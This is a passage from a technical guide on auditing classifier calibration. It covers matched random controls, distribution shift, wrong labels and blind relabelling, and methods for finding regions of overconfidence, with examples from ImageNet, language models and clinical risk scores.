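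The failures also varied by category. On ImageNet-25, accuracy on "big cat" fell from 96.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on "dog" fell only from 98.7% to 96.0%. The training data contained three subtypes of big cat and 117 of dog. To test whether this variety mattered, Su and colleagues changed the number of subtypes but kept the number of pictures per category the same. With four subtypes per category instead of one, the difference in calibration error between new and familiar subtypes fell from 31 to 23 points.

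These figures probably overstate the problem for classifiers that start from a pretrained network. When Su and colleagues used one on ImageNet-25, the difference in calibration error fell from 19.2 to 12.8 points, and confidence responded to new subtypes almost as much as to corruption. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were better calibrated on changed data. All these results are for images, and most of Su and colleagues' results come from single training runs, although a second run gave similar differences.

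### Labelling a matched random sample

The auditor can measure the effect of a changed pool directly by labelling a matched random sample. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the searched items by predicted class and recalibrated confidence, using narrow bins.
2. For each bin, draw the same number of items at random from the whole audited pool.
3. Label the drawn items and compute their SDR with the same recalibrated confidences.
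4. Divide the SDR of the searched items by the SDR of the random ones.

The random items should come from the whole pool, including items already searched. If the search has removed many of the errors, a sample from the remainder will contain too few errors, and the search will look better than it was. If a sampled item already has a label, the auditor can reuse that label.

Matching the confidences prevents a fault in the recalibration map from distorting the comparison. In the earlier example with scores of 0.80 and 0.99, a single temperature left 1.6 times as many errors as expected at the higher score, but the overall SDR was only 0.85. A search that picked items at random from those scored 0.99 would therefore look almost twice as productive as an unmatched random sample. A matched sample would also have an SDR of 1.6, so the apparent advantage would disappear. The random search in Bennette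 and colleagues' experiments came close to this control.

If the random sample has an SDR well above 1, the auditor can refit the calibration map on that sample's labels. For example, if 100 random items at 0.90 contain 20 errors instead of 10, the new map lowers 0.90 to 0.80, and the auditor should judge the search against an expected error rate of 20%. A hundred labels are enough to fit little more than a single new temperature, which may not hold outside the range of confidence that the search covered.

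Li and Hoiem similarly suggest that developers may do best to obtain a small validation set sampled in a different way. They first tried a formula that raised the temperature for unusual-looking pictures. When they fitted it on familiar pictures, the temperature usually didn't depend on how unusual a picture looked, because those pictures contained too little information to fit that relationship. When they included unfamiliar faces in the fitting data, the formula did better than an ordinary temperature fitted on the same data.

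### Reading the two ratios together

Suppose the search and the matched random sample each contain a hundred items with a recalibrated confidence of 0.90, which implies ten errors. These invented results illustrate the main possibilities:

| Errors in random sample | Errors in search | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | No excess in either |
| 20 | 21 | Confidence is too high across the pool |
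| 10 | 21 | The search favours inputs on which confidence is too high |
| 20 | 42 | Both |

When both SDRs are high and about equal, the search has done no better than random draws. The data may have changed, or the map may have been wrong from the start. To find out which, the auditor can apply the map to held-out validation data. If it predicts the right number of errors there but too few in the pool, a change in the data is the better explanation.

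When only the search has a high SDR, neither miscalibration nor a change that affects all inputs equally can explain the difference. The auditor may have found a systematic error, though wrong labels or chance could still be responsible. If both SDRs are high but the search's is much higher, the auditor should refit the map before judging how much the search adds. In the last row, for example, refitting lowers the search's SDR from 4.2 to 2.1.

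If neither SDR is above 1, the audit has found no sign of either problem, though the classifier may still fail on a kind of input that the search didn't reach. The random sample can also have a high SDR while the search has one near 1, for instance if the pool contains new subtypes and the search mostly chose inputs from familiar subtypes. An auditor who looked only at the search would then miss a general problem.

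The control doubles the number of labels needed if the two sets are the same size, and a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the SDR. With a hundred random items at 0.90 confidence and a correct map, the number of errors will usually lie between four and 16, so the SDR could be from 0.4 to 1.6. Estimating it to within a fifth takes about 900 labels. The labels also give a fair estimate of accuracy in the range of confidence searched, and they can serve as the control for several searches that cover the same range.

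A random sample can also miss a rare kind of input. If a new breed makes up 1% of the predictions at 0.90, a random sample of 100 will include no pictures of it 37% of the time. Even if the classifier gets every picture of that breed wrong, the expected number of errors rises only from 10 to about 11. An SDR near 1 in the random sample therefore rules out a large general change, but not a rare new subtype. A search may find that subtype, and the result will then look like the third row of the table.

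### Is failure on a new subtype a shift or a systematic error?

One could argue that a failure on new subtypes should count only as a shift. The validation data contained no such inputs, so even careful fitting of the map would not have revealed the problem. When Su and colleagues fitted a temperature on the new subtypes, most of the calibration error disappeared, as it would with ordinary miscalibration.

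Errors under shift can still be systematic. "Shift" refers to why the validation data gave no warning, and "systematic error" refers to where the excess errors occur. If a classifier mislabels most pictures of a new breed, at a rate well above what the recalibrated confidence implies, and does so again with fresh pictures of that breed, it meets the definition of a systematic error even though the breed was missing from the validation data.

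How the failure appears in an audit depends on how common the new subtypes are. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet-25 after temperature scaling, random draws from a pool made up entirely of new subtypes have an SDR of 1.8, which looks like a general shift. If only a tenth of the pool is new, and we assume for simplicity that the classifier's confidence is exactly right on familiar subtypes, random draws have an SDR of about 1.2, while a search that labelled only new subtypes would still have an SDR of 1.8. These figures ignore the matching of confidences. The classifier makes the same mistakes in both pools, but the second result looks more like a systematic error.

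The cats-and-dogs experiments also illustrate this distinction. Lakkaraju and colleagues trained their classifier only on black dogs, so light dogs were new to it, and its errors on them were systematic and involved a shift. Bennette and colleagues removed only black cats from the training pictures. Light dogs presumably remained in both the training and the validation data, so the errors they found on light dogs needn't have involved a shift. The black cats were a new subtype, but a classifier that relies on colour would tend to call them dogs, so a search covering only "cat" predictions would tend to miss them.

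Any boundary between rare familiar inputs and new ones may also be somewhat arbitrary. In *Beyond Confidence*, Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ranked pictures by their distance from the training data. Some were ordinary photographs, and others showed the same objects as toys or origami. Among predictions with at least 94% confidence, confidence exceeded accuracy by 3 percentage points for the most typical fifth of the pictures and by 15 points for the least typical fifth. The overconfidence increased gradually between these extremes.

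To decide what to do, the auditor can check whether the validation data include the kind of image the classifier is failing on. If they contain light dogs and the classifier gets too many of those wrong too, the error was already present at validation but hidden by the overall average. If the classifier handles them well there, something about the light dogs in the pool has changed, such as the camera or the background. If the validation data contain no light dogs, the auditor needs some collected and labeled before fitting a separate correction for them or confirming that a repair has worked.

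## When the label is wrong

An auditor counts an error whenever the prediction and the label disagree, but the mistake may be the labeller's. If someone labels a photograph of a cat "dog", a classifier that predicts "cat" with 99% confidence appears to have made a high-confidence error. Wrong labels can therefore inflate the error count even if the classifier is well calibrated and handles every kind of input equally well.

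Researchers look for the same disagreement to find wrong labels. Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), starts with a classifier's probabilities for items left out of its training data. It estimates how many labels are wrong, then lists that many items, starting with those where another class's probability most exceeds that of the given label. With two classes, these are the most confident disagreements, so a search for high-confidence errors would put the same items first.

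Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied the method to ten widely used datasets and paid people to check the results. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 validation images. Five people reviewed each flagged image, and the label counted as correct if at least three of them agreed with it. By this standard, 2,524 labels were correct and 2,916 were wrong. The flagged images were therefore a nearly even mix of classifier mistakes and labelling mistakes, and people had to look at the images again to tell which were which.

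### Two wrong labels in a hundred

Suppose a two-class classifier is perfectly calibrated, and labellers get 2% of the items wrong at random. A prediction then looks wrong if it is wrong and the label is right, or if it is right and the label is wrong:

apparent error rate = (1 − s) × 0.98 + s × 0.02

Of 10,000 predictions at 0.99, 100 are wrong and 9,900 are right. The labellers' mistakes hide two of the errors and make 198 correct predictions look wrong, so the auditor counts 296 errors instead of 100. The apparent error rate is 2.96%, which gives an SDR of about 3. At 0.70, the same mistakes raise the error rate only from 30% to 30.8%, which gives an SDR of 1.03.

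| Confidence | Implied error rate | Apparent error rate | SDR | Share of apparent errors due to a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 30% | 30.8% | 1.03 | 5% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 11.6% | 1.16 | 16% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 6.8% | 1.36 | 28% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 2.96% | 2.96 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 2.10% | 21 | 95% |

Wrong labels can account for most of the apparent errors an auditor finds among high-confidence predictions, even when the rate of wrong labels is too low to matter much at low confidence.

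*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) used later relabellings of ImageNet to decide which original labels were wrong, and found that 11.1% were. Among the images that a single ResNet-50 misclassified, the share was 28%. There were 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main comparison misclassified, and 61% of those with a clear verdict had a wrong label. In an equally large set, made up of the images whose labels the classifiers gave the lowest probability, the share was 58%. Only 11% of the images that every classifier got wrong were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the cases an auditor would hope to find.

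These shares may be somewhat too high. The people who relabelled ImageNet worked with suggestions from other models, which could have biased their answers towards what classifiers tend to predict.

### Noise in the validation labels

If labellers made the same random mistakes in the validation data, recalibration accounts for them. Only 97.04% of validation predictions made with 0.99 confidence would match their labels, so the recalibration map lowers that confidence to 0.9704. The implied error rate rises to 2.96%, and a random sample has an SDR of 1 again.

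A single temperature can't match confidence to apparent accuracy at every score. Random labeling errors limit apparent accuracy to 98%, however confident the classifier is, but temperature-scaled confidence can still approach 100%. A temperature of 1.32 gives the right confidence at a score of 0.99, but at 0.999 there are four times as many apparent errors as the scaled confidence implies.

The corrected confidence now estimates how often the classifier agrees with a labeller rather than how often it is right. This matters if the auditor labels the searched items more carefully than the developer labelled the validation data. If the search had no wrong labels, a sound classifier would have an SDR of only 0.34 at 0.99, and a kind of input with three times the original implied error rate would look normal.

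In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) saw confidence fall in this way when they trained Laya, the text classifier that was often wrong at 80% confidence. With clean labels, Laya's average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. When they corrupted a fifth of the labels at random, including those used to fit its temperatures, its average confidence was 12.3 points below its accuracy. They can't say how much of the change came from the temperatures and how much from the training.

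Recalibration does not correct for label noise that is concentrated in a group the search examines. Suppose all the wrong labels fall on blurred pictures, which make up a tenth of the data, and labellers get 20% of those wrong. The overall rate of wrong labels is still 2%, and the map still lowers 0.99 to 0.9704, which implies an error rate of 2.96%. But the apparent error rate on blurred pictures is 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.2, or 20.6%, about seven times the implied rate.

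A search that labelled only blurred pictures would have an SDR of 7, compared with about 1 for a matched random sample. This would look just like a systematic error, even though the classifier is right on 99% of the blurred pictures. Fresh pictures wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same labellers would make similar errors on them.

Real label errors are often this uneven. Larson and Leach (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in RVL-CDIP, the standard collection for testing document classifiers. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. Lin, Krever and colleagues (*Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, 2026) report that experts' corrections to wildlife records from Kenya clustered strongly by camera station.

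### How many labels are wrong?

Estimates of how many labels are wrong in a single dataset vary with the counting rule and the relabelling used. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven people to relabel the ImageNet validation images and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Lin and colleagues used the same new labels, known as ReImageNet, but kept only the 30,908 images with one valid label both before and after relabelling, which lowered the rate to 8.09%. Guo's figure of 11.1% also comes from ReImageNet, but an older relabelling of the same images gives 15.7%. The two relabellings agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the images.

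An auditor therefore has to decide what counts as wrong before estimating an error rate. Lin and colleagues calculate that a simple random sample would need about 750 checked labels to estimate the 8.09% rate to within two percentage points. They treat the experts' answers as correct but acknowledge that experts can be wrong.

Wrong labels don't always explain much of a classifier's error count. Khan and Misri used a language model from another family to label Laya's 1,065 test items independently, and its labels differed from the official ones on 37. Versions of Laya trained on all the data made 140 errors on average, 15 of them on disputed items. Even if every disputed label was wrong, those labels would account for about 11% of the errors.

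Laya was wrong on 13% of the test items, so its own mistakes far outnumbered the disputed labels. The 11% includes errors at every confidence level, and the share may be higher among confident errors. Language models produced all the texts and labels, so the result is weak evidence about human labellers.

### Wrong labels that the classifier repeats

Checking where a classifier disagrees with the labels can reveal only the wrong labels that the classifier doesn't share. The highest reported accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, measured against the original labels. If 10.5% of the test labels are wrong, as in the whole collection, a model that disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels must agree with almost nine in ten of the wrong ones.

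The model has probably learned some of the labellers' regular mistakes from the training data. It may also have memorised individual pages, since Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. All of these answers count as successes in the accuracy figure, which doesn't show how confident the model was in them.

The problem is worst on the training data. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image classifiers until they reproduced at least 99% of the wrong labels in their training sets, so comparing predictions with labels found at most 1% of them. Their own test, which examines how each example would change the network's weights, found 31 to 72%, but it requires access to the network and its training examples, and an outside auditor usually has neither.

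### When competent people disagree

Some labels fail a check even though nobody made a mistake. Of the 2,916 ImageNet labels that failed Northcutt and colleagues' check, 1,428 had a clear replacement, because most of the five people who reviewed the picture chose the class the method suggested. For another 597 pictures, most reviewers saw both the labelled object and the suggested one. For 293 they saw neither, and for the remaining 598 no answer had a majority.

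An image can be hard to label and still have only one right label. Volkov and colleagues found a photograph that was labelled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder. The two species look nearly identical to non-experts, so asking more of them would not have settled the matter. Volkov and colleagues settled it by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. An ambiguous image, such as a photograph of a desk with a mouse and a keyboard, has two right labels, and an auditor should accept either.

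Other cases have no right answer. In VQA v2, a collection of questions about pictures, ten people answered each question, and the most common answer became the official one. Guo found that fewer than half of the ten had given the official answer for 19% of the questions, and for 66% of the questions that six models all failed. Guo treats these as signs of disagreement, not as verified errors.

When careful labellers remain split, the auditor can count a fraction of an error. If three out of five say "dog", two say "cat", and the classifier answered "cat", that is 0.6 of an error. If the classifier's confidence was 99%, the expected error was only 0.01, so it was badly overconfident about a picture on which people can't agree. Leaving such pictures out would hide this overconfidence. Where there is a clear majority, the auditor should use the majority's label, because counting every stray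 vote as a fifth of an error would bring the labellers' random slips back into the total.

### Relabelling blind

Before accepting an excess of errors, the auditor should have the items labelled again:

1. Combine the apparent errors with the apparent successes, or with a random sample of them, from both the search and the matched random sample. Add some items whose true label is known, and shuffle everything.
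2. Give each item to at least three people who have not seen it before. Hide the old label, the prediction, the confidence and the reason for choosing the item.
3. Use the majority's label where it is clear, and send hard cases to an expert. Count fractions for those that remain split.
4. Compare every prediction with the new label and recompute the SDRs. If only a fifth of the successes went back to the labellers, each error found among them counts as five.

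Using several labellers helps because they rarely make mistakes on the same item. If each is wrong on 2% of items independently, a majority vote of three is wrong on about 0.12%, and the SDR of a sound classifier at 0.99 falls from 2.96 to 1.12. A majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that the labellers share, as with the snake.

The labellers don't see the classifier's prediction, so it can't influence them. Northcutt and colleagues showed people both the given label and the suggested one, and Volkov and colleagues displayed a model's top 20 predictions beside each picture. Showing predictions helps people notice objects they would otherwise miss, but Volkov and colleagues concede that it may influence their decisions. In an audit, influencing labellers towards the classifier's answer would hide real errors.

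Testing labellers on items with known labels shows how many errors they miss. For part of one image collection, Guo relied on a single person, who judged 41% of the labels wrong. That person missed four of 14 labels known to be wrong, and correcting for this raised the estimated error rate to 57%. With so few known items, the true rate could be between 40% and 90%.

The fourth step compares the prediction with the new label because the prediction can be wrong even when the original label is also wrong. For example, 293 ImageNet pictures showed neither the labeled object nor the suggested one.

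Relabelling only the apparent errors would save money, but it biases the result in the classifier's favour because it can turn an error into a success and never the reverse. If the labelling mistakes are random, the bias is small at high confidence. In the example with 10,000 predictions at 0.99, a perfect recheck of the 296 apparent errors finds 98 of the 100 real ones. The bias becomes serious when the classifier repeats the labellers' mistakes, since those errors are counted as successes and never rechecked.

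Guo measured this on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of pictures that an earlier classifier had failed to recognise. Accepting the corrected labels as well as the original ones, which can only remove errors, raised the best model's accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then accepted only labels for objects in the picture, and left out pictures that showed none of the 1,000 classes. Under this rule, 26% of the model's errors became successes but 13% of its successes became errors, so its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%.

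Recounting the errors after relabelling can change an audit's conclusion. In one of the invented results above, a search turned up 21 errors among a hundred items and the matched random sample contained ten, while the confidences implied ten in each. Suppose relabelling shows that nine of the search's 21 apparent errors were correct predictions and one of its 79 apparent successes was an error. The search's total is then 13 errors. If the random sample loses one error and gains another, its total is still ten, and the ratio of search errors to random-sample errors falls from 2.1 to 1.3.

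The implied number of errors depends on the validation labels, so the auditor should have a random sample of those relabelled too. If the labelling errors are random and affect 2% of a two-class set, the true accuracy at any score is (apparent accuracy − 0.02) / 0.96, so an apparent accuracy of 0.9704 means a true accuracy of 0.99. If the errors cluster in one class or one kind of input, no single correction will work, and the auditor has to refit the calibration map on relabelled data.

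## Finding the inputs on which the confidence is wrong

When the searched items contain excess errors and the matched random sample does not, the classifier is probably overconfident on some kind of input that the search favours. Sometimes people can tell which kind by looking at the pictures, as they did with the light-coloured dogs. When they can't, a program can compare accuracy across regions, meaning sets of inputs defined without using their true labels.

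### Splitting predictions that share a confidence

An auditor can't compute the grouping loss directly, because it depends on q(x), but can estimate the average accuracy of a region. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use these averages to find a lower bound on the loss. Among predictions with the same confidence, the variance of q is the variance between the regions' average accuracies plus the average variance within the regions. The variance within regions can't be negative, so the variance of q is at least as large as the variance between regions.

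In the earlier example of 1,000 predictions at 0.95, the grouping loss was 0.0182. Suppose an auditor doesn't think of coat colour and splits the pictures by background instead, and the 200 with pale backgrounds include all 100 light-coloured animals. Accuracy is 72.5% on those 200 pictures, 95% on the other 800 and 90.5% overall. The lower bound on the grouping loss is then 0.2 × (0.725 − 0.905)² + 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.905)², or 0.0081, which is less than half the true loss. Splitting by coat colour would detect the whole loss, and splitting by whether the animal faces left or right would probably detect none of it.

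The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the labelled predictions into 15 bins by confidence, and divide them into two halves with the same spread of confidences.
2. On one half, grow a decision tree within each bin to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. The tree's features are the values in the network's second-to-last layer, and its leaves are the regions.
3. On the other half, measure the accuracy of each region and the variance between regions.
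4. Subtract the part of this variance that comes from sampling and from binning.

The sampling correction matters because measured accuracies differ by chance. If ten regions of 30 predictions all have a true accuracy of 90%, chance alone produces an average variance of 0.0027 between them. With n predictions in a bin, an accuracy of c in the bin, and nⱼ predictions and an accuracy of aⱼ in region j, the corrected estimate is

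Σ (nⱼ/n)(aⱼ − c)² − Σ (nⱼ/n) · aⱼ(1 − aⱼ)/(nⱼ − 1) + c(1 − c)/(n − 1)

The binning correction is needed because a bin contains a range of confidences, and the tree may simply separate the higher ones from the lower ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues fit a smooth curve of accuracy against confidence and subtract the variance of that curve within each bin. In simulations where they knew the true grouping loss, the corrected estimate came close to it if the regions were small enough, and the uncorrected one was much too high. They suggest about a dozen predictions per region.

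The bound holds for any division of the inputs, so an auditor who can't see inside the classifier could use another network's features. But the estimate depends on how well the tree divides the inputs, so a low one may mean either that the grouping loss is small or that the tree has missed the regions where the confidence is wrong.

### Where networks show grouping loss

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 networks trained on ImageNet, using 30,000 pictures of ImageNet objects in the form of paintings, toys, tattoos and so on. Most had a substantial grouping loss. After isotonic regression, ConvNeXt Tiny was calibrated overall, but it was strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. The regions seemed to differ in the style or realism of the pictures. In a separate comparison by style, the networks did worse than average on embroidery, cartoons and tattoos and better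 than average on sketches.

The method detected little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Results were similar for a publicly available version of BART, a language model, that judges whether a question from Yahoo Answers belongs to a given topic. Its training covered five of the ten topics. The method detected grouping loss on the other five, both before and after recalibration, but gave no evidence of it on the five covered in training.

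These results, from networks of 2022 or earlier, suggest that unfamiliar data make systematic errors more likely. They are weaker evidence that familiar data are safe, because the method gives only a lower bound on the grouping loss. A region can also mostly correspond to a predicted class. There were too few pictures per class to estimate the loss for each class separately, so a network that was overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others would also show a grouping loss. An auditor can check for this by first recalibrating each predicted class separately.

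Recalibration can't reduce the true grouping loss, but it can increase it if the map merges scores of different accuracy. Isotonic regression merges scores into steps, but the results before and after it led to the same conclusions. If an auditor's estimate of the grouping loss falls after recalibration, the drop has some other cause, such as predictions moving to different bins.

### Estimating the miscalibration field

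Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the miscalibration field at each input instead of drawing regions in advance. They start from the residual z − s, where z is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.90, the residual is 0.10 or −0.90. A single residual says little, so they average the residuals of similar inputs:

estimated δ(x) = Σ Kᵢ · (zᵢ − sᵢ) / Σ Kᵢ, with Kᵢ = exp(−dᵢ² / σ²)

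Here dᵢ is the distance between x and labelled item i, and σ determines how quickly an item's weight falls with distance.

The result depends on which inputs count as similar. A language model's internal representation tends to group questions by subject. If the model is overconfident on half of the questions in a group and underconfident on the rest, their residuals cancel. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore train a small network to rearrange the inputs to maximize the average squared estimate. This brings together inputs whose residuals tend to have the same sign.

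Without a further constraint, the network could achieve this by moving every item far from all the others. Each estimate would then equal the item's own residual. For a perfectly calibrated classifier with 90% confidence, the average squared residual is 0.09, so chance alone would look like a strong field. To prevent this, training adds a penalty whenever the weights around an item sum to less than 20. Averaging over 20 equally weighted neighbours, chosen in advance, would reduce the contribution of chance to 0.0045. Some noise can remain because training favours neighbours that make the estimates large.

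On the artificial data with three clusters, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on held-out points, although the method was not given the cluster labels. The method also recovered wave-shaped fields, but did less well when the waves were both weak and closely spaced. A network trained to directly predict the residuals failed on closely spaced waves even when they were strong.

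With real data, the true field is unknown, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar choose the σ and penalty strength that give corrected confidences the lowest Brier score on validation data. Across 25 wave patterns, this lowered the correlation by a median of only 0.008 compared with the best possible choice, but by more than 0.4 in two of the five weakest patterns.

### Twelve language models

They then applied the method to twelve language models that had not been trained to follow instructions, using four datasets. Three contained multiple-choice exam questions, and in the fourth, HH-RLHF, a model had to predict which of two responses a person preferred. For each of the 48 pairs of model and dataset, they selected the test items with an estimated field below −0.05 and those with one above 0.05. They compared the larger of the two sets' calibration errors with the error for the whole test set.

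In 18 combinations, the error was at least 0.06 higher in the worse set, which contained 41% of the test items on average. The difference was 0.13 for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF, but close to zero for all six Qwen and Gemma models on one set of medical questions.

A difference of 0.06 is not enough to establish a systematic error. When Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the training labels for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF and repeated the search, they still found an average difference of 0.063. The true labels gave a larger difference than the shuffled ones in all six combinations they checked this way.

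Ordinary miscalibration can also produce such a difference. The earlier classifier was right on 80% of its predictions at 0.80 but on only 95% at 0.99. Its average calibration error is 0.02 overall and 0.04 at the higher score. A region containing only predictions at 0.99 would therefore show a difference of 0.02, even though accuracy does not vary among inputs with the same confidence. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar learned their fields from the original scores, so their results may include differences caused by ordinary miscalibration. An auditor can largely avoid this by recalibrating first and learning the field from the corrected scores.

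Their comparison with isotonic regression and temperature scaling is more informative. For an overconfident input, the local correction multiplies the confidence by 1 − tanh(α|δ|), where δ is the estimated field and α is a constant fitted on validation data. With δ = −0.45 and α = 1.14, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.50. For an underconfident input, the correction moves the confidence towards 1 in the same way.

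The score-based methods often made confidence worse where it had been accurate. On average across the models, the local correction improved confidence in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions without making it worse for the remaining items. The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because the estimated field it uses also defined the regions. Its advantage over isotonic regression in the worst region tended to be smaller when the field varied less between inputs. If a model is about equally overconfident everywhere, isotonic regression may be enough.

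The smallest of the four datasets had about 12,000 labelled items, far more than most auditors can obtain. The method also doesn't describe the regions it finds. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with known subjects, the regions mixed questions from different subjects. An auditor would have to read examples from a region, guess what they have in common and test the guess.

### Pockets learned from the outcome

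Regions learned from one classifier's mistakes may not suit another classifier. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, therefore learn regions from the outcome itself, such as whether a patient died. The same regions, which they call pockets, can then serve for auditing several models. The method works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into 40% for fitting models, 30% for discovering pockets and 30% for the audit. If patients from one hospital may resemble each other, keep each hospital in a single part.
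2. On the discovery data, train a random forest (a large set of decision trees) to predict the outcome. Two patients are similar if many of the trees place them in the same leaf.
3. Link each patient to the most similar others and divide the resulting network into closely linked groups, which become the pockets.
4. Fix the rule that assigns patients to pockets, then apply it to the audit data. Set aside the few patients who don't clearly resemble any one pocket.
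5. In each pocket, compare the average predicted probability with the actual rate of the outcome.

The forest can obscure an error that follows one strong predictor, so Modenesi and colleagues also build a second set of pockets from a linear regression and audit both sets.

They widen the confidence intervals so that all of them should hold at once, and allow for similarities among patients from the same hospital. They test a pocket only if it has at least 100 audit items and the model predicts at least ten events and ten non-events there. This makes it more informative when they detect no error in a pocket. If that pocket's interval runs from −1 to +1 percentage points, the audit has ruled out a larger average error there, but an untested pocket could still have one.

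To test the method, they planted errors in simulated data and scored how well each audit picked out the affected items, using the F₁ score, which is 1 if the audit flags exactly the right items. At the smaller of two error sizes (5 percentage points for yes-or-no outcomes), the combined audit beat every available alternative in 12 of 15 scenarios. In three of those scenarios, errors in opposite directions largely cancelled overall, and a check on the whole dataset raised an alarm in at most 0.7% of runs.

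The method did worse than regions learned from the model's residuals when the error depended on a feature unrelated to the outcome, scoring 0.07 and 0.43 in the two such scenarios against 0.17 and 0.75. It also did worse, scoring 0.28 against 0.69, when the error affected only one end of a feature whose two extremes both changed the risk. At the larger error size, it beat every alternative in only eight scenarios and did worse than at least one in six. Modenesi and colleagues did not compare it with published systems for finding regions with many errors.

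The forest could easily do poorly on the light-coloured dogs too. If coat colour is unrelated to species in the discovery data, a forest trained to tell cats from dogs will tend to ignore it. Its pockets would then mix light and dark dogs, diluting the excess errors on the light ones. An auditor could train the forest only on pictures that the classifier labelled "cat", but every dog in that set is an error, so the forest would be learning from the classifier's mistakes after all.

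### Intensive care, X-rays and chronic illness

Modenesi and colleagues audited APACHE IVa, a score that predicts an intensive-care patient's chance of dying in hospital, on 20,923 stays at 40 hospitals. It predicted 11.0% mortality, while 8.1% of patients died. The error varied between pockets:

| Pocket | Predicted mortality | Actual mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, mostly without a blood-gas test | 5.4% | 2.4% |
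| Moderate risk | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| Mostly on ventilators | 21.2% | 16.9% |

The low-risk and moderate-risk pockets have nearly the same predicted mortality but very different actual rates. Multiplying every prediction by 0.74 would correct the overall total, but it would lower the predictions to 4.0% in the low-risk pocket and 4.2% in the moderate-risk pocket, leaving them nearly equal. This suggests a correction based on the score alone would not work. The evidence isn't conclusive, because two pockets with the same average can contain different ranges of scores.

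They could not test a fourth pocket, of neurological patients, because too many of its stays came from a single hospital. The analysis was also exploratory, since they added it after looking at the outcomes. The finding for the low-risk pocket would hold at the stricter level their simulations suggest for patients grouped by hospital, but the finding for ventilated patients would not.

They also audited two chest X-ray classifiers after recalibrating them to detect fluid around the lungs. Neither had a detectable overall error, but both gave probabilities 23 to 28 percentage points too low in a pocket with 3% of the images, and 5 to 8 points too high in another pocket, where nearly all the discovery images were front-to-back views. An error of 25 points in 3% of the images changes the overall average by less than one point, so an overall check could easily miss it. However, the labels came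 from written reports, and if they are often wrong for one kind of image, the same pattern could appear without any fault in the classifiers.

Pockets can also help explain a difference between groups of people. In synthetic data based on records from an American care-management programme, Modenesi and colleagues used isotonic regression to turn a commercial score into a prediction of how many chronic conditions a patient had. The average prediction was almost exactly right, but it was 0.78 conditions too low for the sickest third of patients. That pocket held 49% of the Black patients' records and 33% of the White patients'. Within it, the prediction fell short by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for White patients. Correcting every prediction in the pocket by the same amount would address the shared error but leave this difference.

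### Regions that are only hard

Slice discovery is the search for coherent sets of inputs on which a model performs badly. Most methods look for a high error rate or a high loss. One of them, Domino, also describes each set in words, which would help an auditor who had only a cluster of unexplained errors.

Like the bandit search, these methods can favour inputs on which the confidence is low but accurate. Ranking by squared error instead of error rate doesn't solve the problem. If a classifier is 60% confident on blurred pictures and right on 60% of them, its squared error there is 0.24. If it is 95% confident on light-coloured animals but right on only 80% of them, its squared error there is 0.18, so the blurred pictures would still come first.

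Two regions can also have the same error rate but opposite faults. The classifier may be right on 80% of the pictures in both, but 95% confident in one and 65% confident in the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that a search based only on errors would not distinguish them. Comparing errors with recalibrated confidence in each region solves this. The blurred pictures may still be worth improving, but a rule that sends uncertain cases to a person will already catch them.

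### Measuring calibration across many groups

Sometimes an auditor can list the features that might matter, such as camera, location or age, but doesn't know which combination of them makes the confidence wrong. Guy and colleagues generate candidate groups automatically. They choose a feature at random, keep the items above or below its median, and repeat with another random feature until very few items remain. Every set produced along the way becomes a candidate.

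For each group k, they compute Dₖ, the Kuiper statistic, which measures the largest net miscalibration over any stretch of scores. They then report

max over all groups of Dₖ · σ₀ / σₖ

where σₖ is the amount of noise expected in group k if the scores are calibrated, and σ₀ is the same quantity for the whole population. If a group contains a hundredth of the items and its scores are similarly spread, σₖ is ten times σ₀, so its statistic counts for a tenth as much. Without this weighting, the worst group is nearly always a tiny one with a few unlucky outcomes.

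In one test, Guy and colleagues predicted whether Californian households owned a tablet computer. Isotonic regression reduced the statistic for the whole population from 0.057 to 0.004, about what chance would produce. The weighted maximum fell from 0.057 to 0.017, which suggests some groups were still poorly calibrated. The unweighted maximum rose from 0.41 to 0.53. In a smaller test on one county, the worst group after recalibration was defined by language, the householders' sexes, a missing telephone record and two sets of survey weights. Such a group is hard to interpret, and the largest of a thousand statistics will be high partly by chance.

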